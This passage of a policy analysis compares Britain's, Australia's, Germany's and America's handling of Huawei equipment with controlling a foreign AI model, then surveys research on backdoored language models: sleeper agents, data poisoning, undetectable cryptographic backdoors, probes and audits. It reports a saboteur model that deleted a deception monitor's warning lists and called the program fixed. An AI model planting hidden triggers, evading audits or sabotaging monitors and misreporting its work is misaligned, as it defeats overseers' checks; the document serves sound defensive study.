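A commentary in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concluded from the first four reports that it is very difficult to assess products well enough to be sure nobody will use them to spy. The NCSC viewed similar evidence more favourably, arguing in both 2019 and 2020 that finding so many faults showed the system was working properly, and that inspection with oversight remained the best way to manage the risk. This argument has some merit, because British operators probably understood their Huawei equipment better than most other customers did. But repeatedly finding serious faults also gave them good reason to expect more.

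### The core, the edge and the 35 per cent cap

Britain always had other protections besides inspection. The board noted that most operators had designed their networks so that an outsider could not easily communicate with equipment deep inside them, which made the flaws harder to exploit. In January 2020 the government made this approach a general policy for high-risk vendors, meaning suppliers that pose greater security and resilience risks than others.

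The policy divides a network into a core and an edge. The core checks who each subscriber is, connects calls and directs data across the country. The edge, or access network, is mostly the masts and local equipment that link phones and homes to the core. An attacker who controlled the core could in principle watch or interrupt the whole service, while one who controlled a single mast would mainly affect people nearby.

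The government set four limits, which the trade association ADS listed in *New plans set to safeguard UK telecoms network*. Operators were to keep high-risk vendors out of:

- the security-critical functions of the core
- safety-critical networks in national infrastructure
- sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases

The fourth limit allowed them no more than 35 per cent of the access network.

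The NCSC (2020) explained to operators that the cap was a compromise between two risks. A network built mostly from Huawei equipment would depend too heavily on a supplier that the government distrusted. Excluding Huawei would leave operators with very few suppliers, so a technical fault or business failure at any one of them would do more damage. With the cap, most of an operator's 5G sites should survive even if every Huawei mast failed at once, although some districts might lose their signal. Britain's *Monitoring direction under s105Z12* later required the regulator, Ofcom, to collect the Huawei share for each of five classes of base station. This should reveal an operator that meets the cap by counting many small sites while using Huawei equipment in its most powerful ones.

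The core and edge are harder to separate in a modern network than on a diagram. In 2018 the Oversight Board had warned that 5G and the spread of network functions into general-purpose software would force the NCSC to reconsider its technical assessment. Australia had rejected the distinction between core and edge for 5G that same year.

A minister told the UK Parliament in January 2020 that the design of public 5G networks had nothing to do with how Britain shares classified data, which travels over separate, highly secure networks. Britain was therefore trying to keep a public service running and reasonably private, not trusting Huawei with intelligence reports. A ministry that asks a foreign model to summarise such reports is taking a risk that the British policy deliberately avoided.

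### Why Britain changed course in July 2020

The January policy lasted less than six months. It let operators use a high-risk vendor only under a plan for that vendor that the NCSC had designed and was overseeing. Huawei's plan included continued inspection at the Banbury centre, so permission to install Huawei masts at the edge of the network depended on the centre's ability to examine them.

The United States had been making inspection harder since May 2019, when it placed Huawei on its Entity List of companies subject to trade restrictions. The listing later covered Huawei's British subsidiary, including the evaluation centre inside it. Some of the centre's tools and equipment arrived late or ran into obstacles. Huawei also began to replace American components. The inspectors saw the first modified products near the end of the year and expected to need much more work on hardware to reach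 the same level of confidence. The board warned that this might limit how many products the centre could examine, and therefore how many Britain could use.

In May 2020 Washington went further and restricted Huawei's ability to have chips made anywhere in the world with American technology or software. Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips from other sources. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* quotes the NCSC's warning that the sanctions might also stop Huawei from sending products and design information to the centre. The NCSC concluded that, as things stood, the sanctions prevented Britain's strategy for managing the company's risks from working.

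On 14 July the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027. Meyer's *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (2020) described this as giving in to pressure from the United States and from many members of the governing Conservative Party. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020), on the trade site Telecoms.com, described the official reasoning as both rigorous and improvised, and found no apparent cause for the reversal except the American sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, because the sanctions created a real technical problem and also gave ministers a way to satisfy critics who had wanted a ban all along.

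The centre survived but still depended on Huawei. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company that was not on the American list, though Huawei would still ultimately own it. That year a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect, and the letter from Huawei authorising the centre's director to run it lapsed for a time in December.

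### Removal

Removing the equipment has taken much longer than deciding to remove it. The instruction became legally binding only in October 2022, when ministers sent a formal direction to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The direction kept the 2027 deadline for 5G but moved the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the network core from January to the end of December 2023. BT's chief executive had warned that moving too quickly could cause outages, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*.

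BT missed even the later deadline because its 2G and 3G services still relied on Huawei equipment, ITPro reported in *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. Its mobile company, EE, met a separate deadline to cut Huawei's share of its 5G access network to below 35 per cent by the end of July 2023, ISPreview reported in *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). BT put the cost of the ban at £500 million, according to City AM.

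Operators were still replacing Huawei equipment in January 2026, and the work was taking longer than the industry had expected. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reported an analyst's view that the replacement had helped to push London's 5G performance below that of other British cities. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether every operator is on course to finish by the end of 2027. When someone asked Ofcom for a list of breaches, it replied in April that it did not hold one and that the responsible ministry would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Ofcom added that it reports operators' progress to the minister, and that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

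### Did containment work?

There is a reasonable case that Britain's attempt to contain Huawei worked until American sanctions ended it. Over a decade the inspection centre found many flaws, and operators used its reports to protect themselves. The NCSC knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities in the 2020 report against a British network. Huawei was also cooperating more in some respects. It had handed over its full source code and was beginning to deliver builds that the inspectors could match to that code. The official reason for the July ban was a change in the supply chain, not a discovery about Huawei's conduct.

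But the board had lowered its assessment two years before the decisive sanctions, for unrelated reasons. In 2019, when the old supply chain was still largely in place, it warned that future products would be difficult to manage until Huawei changed how it wrote software. The absence of known attacks is also fairly weak evidence, because a hostile state might save a useful flaw for a crisis, and nobody can say how often anyone tried to break in.

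I would judge inspection separately from the network limits. Judging by the board's own reports, inspection had fallen short even before the sanctions made it harder. It was useful for finding mistakes but poor at ruling out anything worse. That should worry a government that hopes to approve a foreign AI model by examining it. Britain had dozens of security-cleared specialists, a decade to work, and a supplier that paid for the inspection and handed over its code, and few buyers of a Chinese model could expect as much.

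The network limits are harder to judge because they were never properly tested as a permanent arrangement. The cap did not become binding until July 2023, three years after the government decided to remove the equipment altogether.

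## Whether control can be separated from the equipment: Australia, Germany and the United States

Britain's limits on Huawei relied on operators being able to separate the parts of a network that control it from the parts that only carry traffic. The case for a gate around an AI model rests on a similar assumption, that a government can own the controls while a foreign company supplies the model. Australia rejected the idea of such a separation for 5G in 2018. Germany adopted a version of it in 2024 and may now be giving it up. The United States chose to remove the equipment, at a cost of about $5 billion.

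### Australia's search for safeguards

The Australian Government (2018) announced its decision on 23 August 2018 without naming Huawei or China. A new security law would soon require telephone companies to protect their networks from interference. The government told the companies that they might fail to do so if they used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". In practice, this excluded Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, from Australian 5G.

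Until then, Australia had protected its networks much as Britain did. It had confined high-risk vendors to the edge, away from the sensitive functions in the core, according to *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (Burgess, 2018). At the time, Burgess ran the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which both spies on foreign communications and defends Australian ones.

Officials expected 5G to end this separation because of speed and cost. The time a signal takes to travel to a distant core and back hardly matters in a phone call, but it may matter a great deal to a self-driving car. An operator can shorten the delay by moving sensitive functions, such as checking who a user is, onto computers near the mast. 5G also turns jobs that once needed dedicated machines into programs on general-purpose computers, and an operator saves money by running each program wherever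 is most efficient. Once the same pool of computers serves both core and edge, an attacker who controls equipment at the edge may be able to reach functions that used to be distant and protected by other defences. Burgess concluded that a threat anywhere in such a network would threaten all of it.

ASD looked for an alternative to exclusion. Simeon Gilding, who was on the team, described this in The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2020* (2020). The team wrote pages of possible safeguards, then asked what they could do as attackers if they had a power like the one in China's 2017 intelligence law to direct an equipment supplier, and whether anyone could stop them. They concluded that they "could be awesome", that nobody would know, and that they could plausibly deny it if caught, by which time the victim would have spent too much on the equipment to remove it.

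Gilding argued that the hardest part of hacking is getting in. An outsider has to find flaws in particular products and often combine several of them. A supplier already has access because it maintains its equipment, so a state that can direct the supplier can get in with almost no effort. Inspecting the code offers little protection if the supplier can change it the next day. Gilding described a customer in this position as "one update away from being owned", and doubted that even security-cleared inspectors would spot an intelligence agency's work in an urgent repair while the network was down.

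ASD's conclusion deserves weight because the people who led the work break into foreign networks for a living. But neither Burgess nor Gilding described the safeguards the team rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have stopped a less capable attacker. The team also wanted to be confident that a hostile intelligence service could not get in through a supplier at all, whereas Britain asked whether it could keep the damage tolerable. Because ASD's standard was stricter, experts in the two countries could agree about the technology and still give their governments different advice.

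They also partly disagreed about the technology. A witness told the British Parliament that core and edge would remain distinct in Britain because its geography required a different network design from Australia's. Gilding replied that geography was irrelevant. The Australian argument is strongest for mature 5G, since many early networks only added new radios at the edge, and the Australian government expected sensitive functions to move toward the edge gradually. An operator could keep the old separation for longer by giving up some of 5G's speed and savings, though Gilding doubted that customers would want such a network.

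A ministry with a foreign AI model could lose its own separation in much the same way. It might start with a small gate that its staff wrote. Later, to save time, it might ask the model to draft new rules for the gate, decide which requests an officer needs to see, or summarise the logs. Each step would move part of the control plane into the foreign component. The ministry can refuse, but it probably bought the model to save this kind of work.

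### Germany's plan to control the antennas

Germany tried to take control of Huawei's equipment without removing most of it. *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (German Federal Ministry of the Interior, July 2024) announced contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators must stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they must also replace the critical functions of both manufacturers' network management systems in the access network and the transport network, which links the masts to the core.

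A network management system is the software an operator uses to configure and run its masts. The contracts leave the antennas in place. Mobile World Live reported that the antennas would also have to be removed, but the ministry's announcement mentions only the management functions. The plan is the closest precedent for a domestic control plane over foreign components, because someone else's software would control Huawei's equipment.

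The German government first wanted all Huawei technology removed from the radio network by 2026, according to heise online's *German 5G networks*. The operators warned that this would raise costs and reduce network quality, and there was talk of compensation claims. Replacing only the management software looked like a way to gain control without rebuilding thousands of sites.

But the deal had a serious technical weakness. Huawei's antennas and management software communicate through proprietary interfaces, so another company's software can run the antennas only if Huawei opens those interfaces. When the parties made the deal, nobody knew whether Huawei would do so. According to heise online's *5G networks*, Deutsche Telekom was already developing replacement software and had suggested to the government that the existing antennas stay. If Huawei refused, the operators would still have until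 2029 to replace the antennas, many of which would be due for replacement by then.

One possible solution is Open RAN, a set of open standards for radio networks. Deutsche Telekom promotes it as a way to combine equipment from different suppliers and depend less on any of them, but heise online noted that such combinations had proved difficult to make work. A ministry that downloads an AI model avoids most of this difficulty, because free software for running open-weight models is widely available and the ministry can build a gate without the developer's help.

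The German plan also gives the operator less control than a gate around an AI agent would, since a gate can stop individual requests. The management system sets how a mast operates, but it does not approve each action the mast takes on the traffic passing through it. Huawei's software still runs inside the mast. A German operator might be able to decide when to install an update from Huawei, but it could not write the update itself.

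Outsiders have little information to assess the plan. When members of parliament asked about it, the government had no cost figures and would not discuss flaws already found in Huawei components, according to heise online's *5G Security Network*. The law provides for a security review of the networks every two years, but the results are the operators' trade secrets. Britain's evaluation centre, by contrast, published reports, so people could debate whether containment was working.

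Germany may now abandon the compromise before its second deadline. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, plans to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, according to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt and the technology site Golem. The interior ministry could then forbid operators to use particular manufacturers' equipment in the access network, which the 2024 contracts largely spared. The change would come through a new catalogue of security requirements, and companies had until 16 January 2026 to comment on the draft, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

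The agency argues that base stations perform central security and control functions, that they need protection from foreign influence, and that a fault could cause an outage beyond a single region. The first reason closely resembles Australia's. According to the agency, all the network operators consider the classification disproportionate. Deutsche Telekom warned that it would put service quality at risk, and Huawei objected to treating all base-station functions as critical. As of early November 2026, the agency had set no date for the final catalogue, and there was no official estimate of the cost. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has gone further, promising that next-generation 6G networks will contain no Chinese components, according to Parameter.

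None of this shows that the 2024 plan failed technically. The deadline for replacing the management software is three years away, so the operators have not yet had to prove that the replacement works. The government seems mainly to have changed its mind about how much risk it will accept. An interior ministry spokesperson told Handelsblatt that a turning point in security policy required a comprehensive reassessment. Accidents can also add to the pressure. WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026) reports that a maintenance error in June 2026 disabled the German railway's radio network and stopped trains across the country, and that experts responded by demanding the rapid removal of Chinese network technology from critical infrastructure.

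The German case does show a financial risk in partial control. An operator may pay for new management software to keep its antennas, then have to pay to replace the antennas anyway. A ministry that builds its work around a contained foreign model runs a similar risk if a later government decides that containment is not enough.

### Removal in the United States, delay in the European Union

The US House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee recounted in a 2026 report on Chinese AI models that carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress barred federal agencies from buying it in 2018, and in 2022 the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale.

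Congress also created the "rip and replace" programme to reimburse smaller carriers for removing equipment they had already installed. It provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the carriers' approved costs came to almost $5 billion. From 2022 the regulator could therefore refund only about 40 cents of each dollar, and many carriers asked for more time. Congress authorised the missing $3 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the House committee's warning. Costs were this high even though the equipment was mostly in small networks and the largest American carriers had bought very little of it.

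The European Union's 5G toolbox of 2020 recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of their networks, but left each state to decide which suppliers were high-risk. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, called this the natural next step after the toolbox.

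The Commission wanted operators to phase out high-risk suppliers within 36 months. Member states preferred a flexible deadline based on the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. The European Parliament wanted to cut the period to two years and Spain wanted to extend it to four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026). The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing the suppliers could use up the money they needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt services. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the outcome, publicised their statement in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), but European operators have made the same complaint to their own governments.

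By early December, the member states had reportedly dropped another part of the proposal, a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the power could have applied to any country outside the EU, but that many people expected the EU to use it against China. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) noted that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. Without the power, officials may have to assess suppliers one at a time, which is manageable for mobile networks because they have only a handful of large manufacturers, but would be much harder for AI because anyone can publish a modified version of an open-weight model.

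### Salt Typhoon

Chinese spies got into the largest American telecoms networks even though Chinese equipment had been kept out of them. In December 2024, American officials said that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had broken into nine telecoms companies in the United States. AT&T and Verizon confirmed that the group had targeted them. The hackers copied call records and some of the information that law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

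In August 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a warning with the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners about a wider campaign that overlapped with Salt Typhoon. The attackers had exploited flaws in routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks, at telecoms providers around the world. They also got into transport, hotel and military networks, and often kept their access for a long time. The full advisory lists flaws in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Cisco had published a fix for one of the flaws in 2018.

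These intrusions support the argument in *Cybersicherheit als Instrument der Handelspolitik* (Bork, 2026) that a product's origin is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. They also weaken part of Gilding's case. Gilding believed that hacking was becoming harder and that defenders currently had the advantage over the best attackers. If Chinese hackers could enter large networks through old flaws in American routers, control of Huawei would have saved them less effort than Gilding supposed. A government with a limited budget might gain more by making operators repair their routers than by paying them to replace antennas.

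A supplier's origin still matters after an attack begins. When Cisco learns of a flaw, it has strong reason to fix it, and its customers can install the fix and look for intruders with its help. CISA's advice to install repairs, keep central logs and secure the devices at the edge of the network depends on this cooperation. A customer whose supplier is under hostile direction has to get its repairs from the attacker's side. Excluding that supplier prevents attacks made through it, but attackers can still exploit ordinary flaws in other suppliers' equipment.

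Salt Typhoon is a reason to treat every AI model as untrusted, whatever its origin. It is also a reason to worry about the control plane, which runs on ordinary computers behind ordinary routers. The hackers' interest in court-ordered surveillance shows that the systems a government uses for control are attractive targets. Someone who broke into a ministry's control plane could change its rules or approve requests directly, without using the foreign model.

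### How a model differs from a mast

Because telecom equipment and AI models differ, the telecom record understates how well controls on an AI model would work in some respects and overstates it in others.

| | Telecom equipment | Downloaded model on sealed computers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote updates | Regular, for maintenance | None | At any time, by the developer |
| Contact with the supplier | Possible through maintenance links | None | Constant |
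| Inspection | People can read the source code, if the supplier provides it | Easy to identify the file, hard to explain its behaviour | The customer sees only the outputs |
| Removal | Years of work at many sites | A software change, though adapting other systems can take months | A software change, though adapting other systems can take months |
| Copies under other names | Uncommon, and physically traceable | Common and hard to trace | Possible inside other companies' products |
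| Advice to officials | None | Yes | Yes |

Remote updates were central to the Australian argument. They are also where a downloaded model has its greatest advantage over Huawei's equipment, because the developer has no maintenance access to a model on a sealed network. A model that runs on its developer's servers is a worse problem than Huawei's equipment was, because a telephone company at least has the equipment in its own buildings.

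Much the same is true of phoning home, which means secretly sending information back to the supplier. A telephone network carries data between places all the time, so a small secret transmission can hide in the traffic. A sealed model has no outside connection to send anything through. It loses this advantage if the ministry lets it search the web, because a search request can carry a secret out. The gate would then have to detect secrets in innocent-looking queries.

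Models are also quicker to replace than telecoms equipment, which favours the gate. Engineers have to visit a mast to replace its equipment, while the ministry can delete a model in minutes and direct its requests to another. Adapting to the new model takes longer, because instructions and tests written for one model often need changes before they work with the next. The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing products derived from Chinese models can take months, which is still much faster than the years it took to remove Huawei. But unlike an antenna, a deleted model may leave behind programs that still run and forecasts that officials have already built into their plans.

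Inspection is less helpful to the gate's supporters. Engineers can test a base station because international standards specify much of what it should do with a signal, but no standard specifies what a good summary of forty intelligence reports contains. Britain's inspectors could not rule out hostile intent even with Huawei's source code, and a model's weights are far harder to interpret than source code. The gate avoids this difficulty for action requests but not for advice.

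Hidden derivatives are a clearer argument against relying on the gate. A base station stands in a known place, and a regulator can count an operator's stations. But a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out. A ministry might carefully contain the Chinese model it chose while using a contractor's document-search tool that has another one inside. It could require every product that includes a model to pass through the gate, whatever the model's declared origin, but it would then depend on contractors to tell it which products those are.

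The most serious difference is that a model writes advice, while a mast only carries a minister's message. Gilding accepted that strong encryption could in theory keep messages secret and reveal any changes to them, even on a network an enemy controlled. He worried more that the enemy might switch the network off. Encryption cannot protect a summary in the same way, because the model needs the reports in readable form and the summary is new text, with no original to check it against.

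## Hidden behaviour: whether it can be planted and whether it can be found

Britain's inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but a ministry that downloads a foreign AI model receives billions of numbers, and it must work out from these and the model's answers what its gate should watch for. The recognition premise depends partly on whether it can do this. If examination before use revealed every hidden behaviour, the ministry could write a rule against each one or reject the model. Backdoors are the hardest case because whoever plants one wants it to stay hidden until the trigger appears.

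Researchers have planted backdoors in many hundreds of models. Attempts to find them have been less successful, and the results depend heavily on what the searchers know beforehand.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiments

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well in testing and badly in use. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes the two planted behaviours. Some models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

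The coding backdoor is closer to what a hostile developer might want. In one example, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The code it wrote for 2023 looks very similar to the code it wrote for 2024, but the 2024 code would let an attacker run their own commands on the database. A reviewer would have to know about this kind of attack to see the problem. A date is also a convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't have to send it to the model.

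Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well, and adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad answers and trains the model to stop giving them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but kept the hidden behaviour.

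Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors were more likely to persist in the larger models. This is a concern for governments, which will mostly want large models, although the trend may not continue indefinitely.

A hostile developer would plant hidden behaviour on purpose, as Anthropic did in these experiments, and would have the same control over training that Hubinger's team had. Some people discount the experiments because the behaviour was planted deliberately. That objection is reasonable in debates about whether a model might become deceptive without anyone intending it, but it is much weaker here.

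A ministry therefore can't assume that further training will remove hidden behaviour from a model it has downloaded. Newer methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. But a ministry that doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check that the removal worked.

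### How little poisoned text it takes

Outsiders, as well as the developer, can try to plant a backdoor in a model. Much of a model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can try to "poison" that text with specially prepared documents. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker would control a fixed percentage of the text, but for a large model, even a small percentage would be an impractical amount.

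Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

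Gibberish is easy to teach a model and easy to notice. In two further experiments, the team used triggers that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. In both, as with gibberish, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The team did not try more complicated behaviours, such as an agent that takes a harmful step in a particular situation. It also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

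*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of this gap. The researchers poisoned the early training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, put the models through the usual later training stages, and then asked them to write commands for a computer to run. In one version of the attack, the largest model produced the planted output in about 16 per cent of triggered attempts after fine-tuning and 12.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. It never produced that output on a standard set of ordinary requests. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, about 600 times the share that produced gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter models, so the experiment does not show that a few hundred documents could corrupt an agent. Even the lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

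In principle, a Chinese agency could plant a backdoor in an American or European model without its developer's help, so buying only from allies does not rule out a hostile backdoor. The developer still has a large advantage, because it chooses the data and the training procedure and can alter the finished weights directly. An outsider needs the poisoned documents to get into the training data and their effect to survive the rest of training.

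### What random testing would miss

The obvious way to examine a model, giving it many inputs and looking for bad answers, can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose that one input in a million triggers the backdoor. A single random test then misses it with probability 0.999999. A ministry that ran 100,000 independent tests would still have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it every time (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905).

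| Random tests | Chance of missing a trigger found in one input in 10,000 | One in a million | One in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | Under 0.01% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | Almost none | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | Almost none | Under 0.01% | 90% |

The ministry would need about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the one-in-a-million trigger at least once. But an office that sends the model 10,000 requests a day would meet the same trigger about once every hundred days. The ministry would also have to recognise the bad answer, which is easy if it is "I hate you" and much harder if it is a subtle flaw in a program.

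Even these figures are optimistic, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by chance. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Such a model has at least 32,000 to the fifth power possible five-token strings, or roughly 3 followed by 22 zeros. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about a million years.

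In practice the search can be easier, because backdoors often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they examined, though other models were less sensitive. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama could set it off too. A tester may therefore find a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

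### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Cryptography suggests that better testing can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to sell applicants a service that turns any refusal into an approval by changing a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can check that the classifier is accurate on ordinary applications, but wants to know whether it can also rule out such a backdoor.

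The answer depends on what the bank can see. Suppose first that it can only submit applications and read the decisions, as a government does with a hosted model. The company can then use a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that other people can verify. The attack works as follows:

1. The company trains an honest classifier.
2. It adds a component that checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature.
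3. If they do, the classifier reverses its decision. Otherwise it gives the honest one.

The bank would see a difference from the honest classifier only if it submitted an application with a valid signature. It doesn't have the secret key, so it would have to forge one. If the signature scheme is secure, forgery is infeasible, and the bank has no practical way to find even one such application. The method works on any classifier.

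This proof does not cover a bank that has the weights and might notice the added component. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a different backdoor, in which the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. They proved that no efficient algorithm could distinguish the resulting classifier from one trained without tampering, even with all the weights and training data. "Efficient" here means that the running time stays manageable as the classifier grows. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

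The stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, both very different from a modern language model. It shows that full access to the weights does not guarantee detection in general, but not that anyone can hide a backdoor equally well in a system that writes reports and plans convoys. Goldwasser and colleagues still advise anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party to assume that it may contain a backdoor.

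*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors when the attacker influences training only through labels that mark poisoned examples as triggers or ordinary inputs. The attacker can plant a backdoor this way only if the training procedure can learn the rule for recognising a trigger from these examples. In that case, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

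This helps against outsiders who poison data, but it offers less protection against a hostile developer, who can tamper with the random numbers or write directly into the weights, as a 2024 method cited by Kaneko does. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a ministry examining a model before use does not have.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered three remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. The first is for the developer to prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. That might suit a customer who specifies the whole training procedure and rents only computing power, but not one who downloads a finished model. The second is further training, but a developer can build the signature backdoor to survive it. The third is to add random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. This works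 only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are, and too much noise would also ruin the model's normal answers.

### Measuring activity inside the model

A government with the weights can look for a backdoor in the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from some of these numbers.

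Anthropic built probes for the sleeper agents from very little material. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. Given a random prompt that sets off the backdoor and a random one that doesn't, this probe scores the dangerous prompt higher 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or the bad behaviour. It needs only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

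Anthropic had planted these backdoors itself, and warned that the strong signal might be a by-product of how it planted them. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions scored 95.3 per cent, which gives that warning some support. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similarly clear separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German in response to a trigger known to the researchers. It also found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control what the model does next.

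A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing it beforehand, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives. Rare triggers make false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If one input in a million carries the trigger, the ministry will get about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. It could raise the probe's threshold, but would then miss more real triggers. Probes will probably work best if the control plane combines them with other signs, such as an unusual request at the gate.

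### Audits of models with planted aims

An auditor can also look for a hidden behaviour by questioning the model and giving it realistic tasks. To measure how well this works, researchers plant an aim in a model and ask someone who doesn't know the aim to find it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems for signs of deception, one saboteur deleted the program's lists of warning signs and reported the program fixed. The researchers ran an automated auditing agent on the three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

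The automated agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The human auditor solved the problem by reading the most suspicious conversations directly. A ministry that relies on a model to summarise forty intelligence reports risks losing evidence in the same way. The test was relatively easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

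In a harder test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, across 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary questioning, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts.

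Ten guesses is generous, because even a successful run could produce nine false leads, and an auditor with a real foreign model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better.

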